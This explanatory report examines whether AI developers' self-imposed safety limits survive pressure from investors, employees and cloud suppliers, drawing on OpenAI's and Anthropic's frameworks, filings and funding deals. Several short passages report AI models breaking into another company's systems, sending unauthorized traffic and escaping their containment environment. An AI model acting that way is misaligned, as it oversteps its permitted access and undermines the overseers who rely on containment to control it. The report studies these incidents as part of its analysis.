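# Binding safety limits on AI developers under investor pressure

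## What a binding safety limit is and who can press against it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published limits on the risks they will take in training and releasing them. They also raise hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, most of whom gain when new models arrive sooner. A safety limit is a stated maximum on the risk a developer will accept, together with an action the developer must take on reaching it, such as a delay, a pause or added safeguards. The limit is binding if the people who would profit from breaching it cannot waive, rewrite or ignore it without facing consequences they do not control. A company can keep a limit that is not binding for years, so whether a limit is binding becomes clear only when keeping it gets expensive.

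Following its safety rules became expensive for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2026. The company was preparing a model called Astra, which did so well on tests of hacking ability that staff could not rule out the level OpenAI calls Critical, the highest in its safety rules. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By August 18 it had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Astra was only part of the reason, since other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work came at "great cost and delays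 to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing costs of the model activity it covered. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical. Two days later it released the model with strengthened protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's August post gave no dollar figure for the delay, but revenue at its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a rough sense of how much money could be involved. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and $17 billion in the third, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If holding back a model had kept third-quarter revenue at the second-quarter level, Anthropic would have taken in $5.4 billion less.

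### The parts of a safety limit

A safety limit needs a measure, a threshold on that measure, an action to take when a model reaches the threshold, and someone who decides whether it has. The rule that Astra ran into, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has all four parts.

The measure is a set of capability tests. Automated tests come first, each with a score that OpenAI has set in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold. Slower "deep dives" by human experts or outside testers can follow. The threshold is defined in words. A model is at Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The action is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified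 safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's top leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

Plenty of corporate writing about risk lacks one of these parts. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* that a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus devoted 80 of its 261 pages to potential risks. Those pages are warnings to people buying the shares and do not require anyone at Anthropic to stop anything.

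OpenAI's document is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The frameworks are weak in the parts that make a limit work. Thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, companies say they "may consider" a pause, and readers often cannot tell who makes the final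 decision.

These scores measure documents, not conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young field will naturally score below industries with decades of practice. The documents have also changed since they were scored. Anthropic's version of such a framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

### Who holds power in a company

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. A share usually carries a right to vote and a right to profits, which arrive as dividends or a rising share price. Shareholders vote to elect the directors, who form the board, and to approve a few large matters such as a merger. The directors hire and dismiss the executives, who decide from day to day which models to train and release. The charter, the company's founding legal document, overrides its bylaws and the board's decisions.

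A charter can also separate the right to profits from the right to vote by creating classes of shares. *Anthropic's IPO filings*, by Reuters, describes an example from Anthropic's prospectus. Ordinary investors get Class A shares with one vote each, and the company's strategic partners get minimal voting rights. A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the voting power over key matters, and a majority of the seven co-founders directs its vote. An investor can therefore hold a large claim on Anthropic's profits and still lose every vote on key matters when most of the founders disagree with it.

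Investor pressure is any use of money, votes, supply or the threat of exit by people with a financial stake who want to change a company's decision. An investor without votes can still refuse to fund the next round, and one that sells the company computing power can also use that supply as pressure. Pressure can come from inside too, since the people deciding on a release often hold shares themselves. Gulf News reported that the listing turned thousands of Anthropic employees into millionaires.

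A few legal terms come up often in disputes over such pressure. A fiduciary duty is directors' legal duty to act loyally and with care for the corporation and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public benefit. A cross-investor holds stakes in two or more competing AI developers, or in a developer and its suppliers. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, has invested in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies. Amazon and Google have a more complicated relationship with Anthropic because they invest in it, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company.

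Outsiders can also see the sums involved most clearly at Anthropic, because it has had to disclose its finances, while OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) on record, and it ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. Its revenue for the nine months to September 30 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to the updated filing cited in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Reuters, which saw the draft prospectus in September, reported $518 billion in planned cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations over the coming years, more than fifteen times those nine months of revenue. To meet obligations of that size, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and a delayed model puts that growth at risk.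 A delay affects shareholders even sooner. At the first-day closing value, a one percent fall in the share price costs them $17.5 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

### The problem of commitment

When a developer first publishes a limit, it gives up very little because the dangerous model does not exist yet, and the promise immediately reassures customers, recruits and regulators. The sacrifice comes later, when the model is ready. By then the developer already has much of the benefit of the promise, so it gains by dropping the limit. Economists call this the commitment problem, or time inconsistency.

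A safety limit is binding when the penalty for abandoning it is large and someone other than the developer controls that penalty. The penalty can include lost trust, lost staff, and perhaps a fine. A developer that cared only about money would keep its promise as long as the penalty was larger than the loss from holding a model back. But that loss grows with the business, and a month's pause that cost little in 2023 can cost billions in 2026. Nothing makes the penalty grow at the same rate. It may be quite small if the developer can retire the old rule in an orderly way, with a new version number and a blog post explaining what it has learned.

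A developer can press against its own limit in good faith. It may come to believe that it drew the line in the wrong place, and it may be right. It may also reason that stopping alone achieves nothing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow itself but not the others, so one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The problem is that every developer can sincerely make this argument just when its own limit starts to hold it back.

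The record so far is mixed. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it replaced that pledge with published goals it grades itself against, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. On the day of the company's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new promise about the pace of training and release, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He may well mean it, but he made the promise before any public shareholder had experienced a delay.

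After the August measures, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it has held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms. This is evidence that a developer can keep a voluntary limit even at a considerable disadvantage to itself, but it is weaker evidence that the developer will continue to do so. On November 30, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits and gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This suggests that the company does not want to pause alone again.

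### Four questions for any limit

Whether a limit can withstand this pull comes down to four questions, which apply equally to a charter clause, a risk officer or a statute:

1. Who can change the limit?
2. Who finds out about a breach?
3. What follows without anyone having to decide it?
4. Who can remove the enforcer?

The Preparedness Framework is a good first case, because OpenAI wrote it voluntarily and the Astra episode put it to use.

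OpenAI can change the limit by itself. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the planned update eleven days after the first Astra finding, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the rewrite came just as models approached the thresholds in the document. The new version may well be stricter, since the August measures went beyond the existing rules, but OpenAI could also loosen the rules by itself. The framework already allows it to weaken safeguards without a rewrite. If a rival releases a model at High (the level below Critical) or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues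 found that several developers measure risk against competitors in this way, and warn that standards could fall collectively.

Outsiders learn about breaches mostly from what OpenAI chooses to tell them. The company promises to publish test results for major releases, redacted where needed, and to bring in outside evaluators when they are available and it thinks a release warrants them. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report violations internally. In August the company disclosed the Astra finding quickly, within a day. But if a developer kept quiet about a breach during internal training, before any release, outsiders would have little chance of learning about it except through a leak. A developer may also fail to recognize a breach. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from their agents in May 2026 but understood what it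 meant only after an audit in July.

Very little in OpenAI's framework happens automatically. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Capital requirements also rest on a number fixed in advance, the minimum share of risk-weighted assets that banks must fund with shareholders' money. Under OpenAI's rule to "halt further development", people at the company decide both when a halt starts and when it ends. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached the threshold, using all the evidence and not a score alone. The halt then lasts until OpenAI itself has specified a suitable standard. In August, some Astra training continued under the new controls while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. Whether that satisfied the rule depends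 on whether those controls met the Critical standard, which was also for OpenAI to judge.

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and OpenAI has at least used its own. OpenAI has also proposed a stronger default, under which training stops unless the developer documents its safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

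Large developers' frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because the law now penalizes violations. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Because developers write their own frameworks, they also have a large say in what they can be fined for.

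Among the enforcers, the members of the Safety Advisory Group are leaders within OpenAI, so they work for the same executives who can reject their advice. This is normal in the industry. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. The Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and executives cannot simply reassign its members. Whether investors could ever influence those members depends on OpenAI's charter and on who appoints the foundation's directors.

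## How investor pressure reaches an AI developer's decisions

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected shareholders to push for speed, so they wrote company rules that give shareholders little say. Investors can still influence decisions about a model by attaching conditions to their money or by selling the company computing power that it cannot easily replace. They also help set the value of the shares that make up much of the staff's wealth.

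### Votes and board seats

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors who approve a delay they dislike. Venture capitalists, who fund start-ups in return for shares, often have closer access. They tend to take board seats and stay in close contact with management, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. They also have a reason to favor risk, since they invest in many companies and count on one or two enormous successes to pay for the rest.

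Investors have limited voting power over OpenAI and Anthropic. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has no shareholders. Microsoft, which has invested billions in OpenAI, once had a nonvoting observer seat on the nonprofit's board but gave it up because of antitrust concerns. Under Anthropic's 2024 charter, preferred shareholders elected one of five directors. Now that Anthropic is listed, public shareholders cannot outvote either the founders or the trust that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives no example of an investor using a vote to weaken a safety rule at either company.

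### Money with conditions attached

An investor without votes can still ask for changes before investing. OpenAI's investors did this twice while the company was planning to restructure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not complete the restructuring within two years. The restructuring mattered to them because earlier investors had accepted a cap on their profits, at up to 100 times what they put in. In spring 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025.

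These terms had much of what OpenAI's safety framework lacks: a date and a sum fixed in advance, and a penalty controlled by someone other than OpenAI. Anyone at the company who wanted another six months to consider the restructuring had to justify the risk of losing up to $20 billion.

However, the terms concerned the company's structure, not the testing or release of any model. OpenAI also wanted the change, arguing that donations and capped profits could not pay for the AI it hoped to build. The two rounds therefore show that investors can make funding depend on a governance decision, but not that they have obtained a weaker safety limit. This pressure also weakens once the company has the money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the $122 billion it had raised in March "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised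 moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

### Computing power and the bills for it

An investor that also supplies computing power can do more damage by leaving than one that supplies only cash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in 2023 that the company's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. A substantial part of Microsoft's investment was probably credits for using those servers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and was central to the negotiations to bring him back. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes no threat to cut off access, but the board would have known that Microsoft could do it.

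Anthropic has spread its purchases over more suppliers, so no single one has the leverage over it that Microsoft had over OpenAI. In return, it has committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to the newsletter thezvi, which cites the prospectus. All three companies are also shareholders. A further deal with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, runs into 2029 and could cost up to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

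Anthropic has committed to a total of about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Both totals are far above the $518 billion in the September draft, although the two filings may not count commitments in the same way. About 80 percent of the spending in that draft was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

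Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so it would need to increase revenue by half to cover those five contracts alone. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that model releases drive customer usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). It added that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. If Anthropic holds back a model, it still has to pay its bills on schedule while it waits for the revenue.

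Still, Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing raised about $79 billion more, and a separate share sale to chipmakers and cloud companies raised another $26 billion. Together these come to more than three times what it must pay suppliers within the year.

A pause in training would also free up computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing bill on serving customers, and it reported that demand exceeded its supply. It could therefore sell some of the idle capacity, at least until customers moved to a rival's newer model. This means the contracts create the most pressure against a pause long enough for Anthropic's models to fall behind. The published accounts of these contracts do not report a supplier asking Anthropic to release a model sooner.

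### Staff who hold shares

Investors can pressure a board indirectly, through the company's employees. When OpenAI dismissed Altman, the company was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares. Outside investors began to pull out of such deals and considered marking OpenAI's shares down to zero. Employees could now lose the fortunes they had expected, and nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. In February 2024, the employees sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

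It is hard to know how much the money mattered, because employees may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a decision that surprised them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* admits that it can only speculate about the causes. But the employees who wanted Altman back for other reasons had no financial reason to hesitate, because a wealthy rival had already offered them work.

Anthropic's employees now have a similar interest in the share price. They could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading (Dina 2026, *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*). Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, with some earlier exceptions, while the founders and the largest holders must wait up to a year. An employee with $5 million in shares who sold 10 percent on the first day would still hold $4.5 million. If Anthropic then announced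 a long safety delay and the price fell by a fifth, that employee would lose $900,000 on paper.

The founders have more to lose in absolute terms, but they depend less on the share price. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth roughly $280 million at the final price. Someone with that much cash has little reason to worry about next quarter's share price, though some people in that position still do. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 percent of their shares.

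### The share price after a listing

Public shareholders who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still push down the share price by selling. A lower price makes employees' shares worth less, so the company may have to offer more of them to keep people. The company would also have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Managers therefore have a reason to avoid news that would disappoint the market, even if no shareholder ever contacts them.

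Investors have punished companies for falling behind in AI. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was losing ground, and Microsoft's shares dropped on the first news of Altman's dismissal. According to thezvi, traders on prediction markets cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4 percent after the company reported that its quarterly revenue had grown by almost half, because they had expected more.

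Much of a fast-growing company's share price depends on profits it has yet to earn. Early estimates for Anthropic ranged from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar, a research firm, to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research, though both firms were looking at the same accounts. A safety delay could therefore cost shareholders far more than the sales it postpones if it convinces them that Anthropic will grow more slowly for years or that the next model will also be late.

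Anthropic keeps the money from the offering whatever happens to its share price. Amodei made this argument on the day of the listing, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times. He has a point, since a company with over $200 billion and founders who cannot lose a vote can ignore its share price for a while, though this becomes harder when it next needs to raise money.

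### Amoral drift

Many shareholders would give up some profit to avoid serious harm, but a company they own might still face pressure to do harm. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) attributes this to amoral drift, the tendency of a company to shed its social commitments because the market rewards companies that do.

In one model, a company can operate in a clean way or in a dirty way that earns more but harms outsiders. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy the clean company for more than its current value, intending to make it dirty. Suppose the company has 1 million shares, the bid is $1 per share above the current value, and making the company dirty would cause $5 million of harm. Every shareholder gives a dollar of harm half the weight of a dollar of their own. A sole owner would gain $1 million, count the harm as $2.5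 million, and refuse the bid.

Each share could instead belong to a different person. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible for harm in proportion to their holdings and to the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. Based on holdings alone, the owner of one share in a million counts $2.50 of the harm. If the chance of deciding the outcome is one in ten million, that falls to a tiny fraction of a cent, so every shareholder accepts the offer.

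| Decision | Gain in money | Harm as the decider counts it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner considers the bid | $1 million | $2.5 million | Refuses |
| Owner of one share considers the bid | $1 | $0.00000025 | Sells |
| Owner of one share votes on the policy | $1 | $2.50 | Votes against |

Scaling by shareholding makes a large difference. If small shareholders felt responsible for the whole $2.5 million, a one in ten million chance of deciding would reduce the amount to $0.25, and they would still sell. At a chance of one in a million, the amount would be $2.50, and they would refuse. With the paper's scaling, they refuse only if their chance of deciding is above 40 percent, which no small shareholder in a large company has.

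The bidder can also make holding out costly with a freeze-out, in which it acquires most of the shares and then forces the remaining shareholders to sell at a lower price. Shareholders who expect the bid to succeed should therefore sell now. Those who expect it to fail should sell too, since they can buy their shares back at the pre-bid price.

The same people would reject the plan in a vote. A vote matters only when it decides the result, so Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if theirs will. The owner of one share then compares $1 with the full $2.50 and votes against, as would anyone who gives the harm a weight of more than one fifth. A shareholder who sells to the bidder collects the extra dollar even if the sale doesn't affect the outcome, whereas voting yes earns nothing by itself.

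Takeovers do not correct the problem, because a buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay its full value as a dirty company, and the cleanup would then make it worth less. Each person who cares about the harm would rather someone else took that loss.

Hart and Zingales acknowledged limits on where their result applies. By 2017, American courts had already made low freeze-out prices difficult, and boards' takeover defenses effectively forced a hostile bidder to win a vote first. They thought the drift might continue anyway where directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price. Nobody can take control of Anthropic without its founders' agreement, so a hostile takeover is not a realistic threat to its safety limits.

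Small shareholders can push down an AI developer's share price even when they support its safety decisions. Suppose a pension fund's members would vote for a safety delay at Anthropic if asked. When the delay is announced, the fund's manager expects the price to fall and sells early to protect the members' savings. One fund's sale hardly moves the price, but if most funds do the same, Anthropic's shares drop sharply after a decision that most of the funds' members supported.

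### Employees and suppliers as superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but left themselves exposed to employees and cloud suppliers, who had more power over them. The chapter calls these groups superstakeholders because they hold large claims on future profits and also provide something the company cannot work without. A company can carry on after a shareholder sells, but it may fail within a month if it loses its researchers or its cloud servers.

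The argument starts with how start-ups pay for scarce staff and expensive computing power. They need both before they have much revenue, and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay in shares. Employees on a salary and suppliers waiting for an invoice to be paid prefer a stable company, since they lose if it collapses and gain little if it grows tenfold. Once they own shares, they gain a great deal from that growth, so riskier strategies become attractive. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to, and the chapter suggests that this may have made it slower to notice what employees and Microsoft would do.

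This fits November 2023 well, but one week is not much evidence for a general rule. Employees who are hard to replace can also use their power to demand more caution. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a letter warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) describes the letter as going viral. Within the week, Amodei published his plan for slowing frontier AI development. The letter may not have caused this, but it showed that an employee can create pressure in favor of safety.

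Anthropic's suppliers also have mixed interests. Google and Amazon gain as shareholders if Anthropic takes risks and succeeds. Each also expects more than $100 billion in contract payments, which it will receive only if Anthropic stays in business. By the chapter's reasoning, the second interest should make them more careful.

The chapter considers a few ways to change what superstakeholders want. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if its models cause accidents. But whoever measures safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Research on similar schemes for social and environmental goals has found that executives nearly always hit their targets, which suggests that boards set easy ones. Shares also typically vest within about three years, while some harms could take much longer to appear.

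Another option is to borrow money from people who care about the mission and pay employees in cash. Legal scholars have designed a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's social purpose. The new shares would reduce the stakes of employees and investors who had pushed for the change. But few lenders would accept low returns on the tens of billions of dollars that a frontier developer needs, and OpenAI had already concluded that donors would not provide that much.

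### When voluntary limits became costly

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argues that a developer that stops alone does not stop the others. It kept to this position in its prospectus, where, by thezvi's reading, it accepts outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

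If competition was the reason for the change, Anthropic would have wanted it even as a charity with no investors. If investor pressure was the reason, Anthropic would have wanted to escape its pledge even when it was far ahead of its competitors, because a delay costs investors money either way. The new rule makes an exception only when Anthropic is not clearly ahead, which fits the competitive explanation better. The evidence that investors asked for the change is only circumstantial.

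In practice, though, the two reasons are hard to separate. Anthropic needs a lot of capital because its rivals spend so much, and it attracts capital by keeping up with them. It also earns enough on its sales that losing them is painful. Tom's Hardware calculates that 85 cents of every dollar of revenue remains after the cost of serving customers. Hart and Zingales point out that good behavior can cost less in a very competitive market, where companies have little profit to give up, but a company with Anthropic's margins has a lot to give up.

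Hart and Zingales also describe almost exactly the dilemma that Anthropic claims to face. If a clean company loses its market to a dirty rival, the result may be more harm than if the clean company had been somewhat dirty itself. Hart and Zingales leave open whether this makes it acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. The argument is serious, but it holds only if Anthropic is right that its rivals would not also slow down.

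OpenAI did slow down later that year, pausing training in August after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause delayed research and required extra computing, but carrying on was also risky. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an embarrassing failure. It is less clear whether OpenAI would stop because of a worrying test result alone, although its precautions over Astra's hacking ability suggest it might.

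Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more, because customers compare the best models available and can change supplier quickly. The newsletter thezvi attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to OpenAI's impressive Astra and to a poor reception for several of Anthropic's own models. By the time of the prospectus, it considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released its next models. OpenAI kept a stronger model off the market while its main rival moved ahead. OpenAI has no public share price, so outsiders could not see investors' daily reactions. No reports have emerged of investors pressing it to release the model.

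OpenAI also put off its listing. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), published on September 12, reports an interview in which Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work still needed on safety and alignment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026), he called it an "ill-advised moment" for a listing and said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. He also insisted that profit incentives must not get in the way of reducing the risk.

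This was probably a smaller sacrifice than it sounded. When OpenAI confidentially filed its first listing documents in June, it warned that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Friar told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if business kept accelerating. Altman's statement a few weeks later ruled out the earlier date but left 2027 in place. OpenAI could wait to list because it had raised $122 billion in March.

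Still, it suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw the timing of a listing as a safety question. Barmann expected Anthropic to reach the same conclusion and postpone its own offering. Anthropic listed ten weeks later. It did not need to go public that autumn to pay its suppliers, because it already had enough cash to cover the following year's payments.

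## Investors with stakes in several AI developers

A shareholder who owns part of only one AI developer gains when that developer beats its rivals to a release. Several of the largest investors in Anthropic also own part of OpenAI, and some own a slice of almost every listed company. When customers move from one developer to the other, these investors' gain on one holding is partly offset by a loss on the other. They also bear some of the cost if a model damages other businesses. In theory, they should want more caution than a shareholder in only one developer. But the biggest investors in both also sell the developers chips and computing power, and they earn more from those sales when all the developers speed up.

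### Who owns what

Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Nine months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

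Amazon initially put in only $15 billion of its planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI. The other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. At the round's valuation of $852 billion, the first payment buys about 1.8 percent of OpenAI, and the full sum would buy about 5.9 percent. By putting off its listing until 2027, OpenAI also delayed the more straightforward of the two ways to obtain the remaining $35 billion.

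*Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation 26 percent, but that only the foundation appoints the board. Those percentages match the October 2025 restructuring and probably predate the 2026 funding round. Microsoft took part in that round, but the amount it invested is undisclosed, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Without that investment, Microsoft's stake would fall to about 23 percent once all the new money arrived. Microsoft and Nvidia also joined Google and several chipmakers in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the listing.

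| Investor | Stakes | Formal power | What it sells to developers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic; up to $50 billion in OpenAI | No votes at Anthropic | Cloud capacity and its own chips, to both | Lichtenberg, November 2026; OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.4% of Anthropic | No votes at Anthropic | Cloud capacity, to both | Lichtenberg, November 2026 |
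| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI before the 2026 round; a smaller purchase in Anthropic | Does not appoint OpenAI's board | Cloud capacity, to both | Pritchard, August 2026; Lichtenberg, November 2026 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion in OpenAI; part of Anthropic's $26 billion share sale | Does not appoint OpenAI's board | Chips, to both | OpenAI, February 2026; Lichtenberg, November 2026 |
| SoftBank | $30 billion in OpenAI, on top of its 2025 investment | Does not appoint OpenAI's board | Data centers, with OpenAI | OpenAI, February 2026 |

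Some large fund managers have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Funds affiliated with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, joined OpenAI's 2026 round along with Fidelity, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists both managers among the investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round.

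Index funds, which buy every company in a market index, also have indirect stakes in AI developers. A manager whose funds hold 7 percent of both Amazon and Alphabet, roughly what BlackRock and Vanguard each hold, has a claim on about 2 percent of Anthropic through those two companies.

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees the technology companies' stakes as hedges against setbacks in their own AI work. If Google's Gemini models lose customers to Claude, Google recovers a little of the loss as an Anthropic shareholder. The hedge is small relative to the company's size. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* estimated that, before the IPO's final pricing, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth around 5 percent of Amazon's own market value.

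The supply contracts are larger. Anthropic's commitment to Google alone stood at about $121.3 billion in the final prospectus. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business and extended it by $100 billion over eight years. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion, so Amazon can expect about $248 billion in payments from two competing developers. Microsoft has a further interest in OpenAI's sales because its revenue share also covers what OpenAI earns through other cloud providers.

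The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic before they grew to this size. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, claims on revenue, some rights to be consulted and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The partnerships could also give the investors access to sensitive technical and business information. Staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other companies to obtain computing power and skilled people, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

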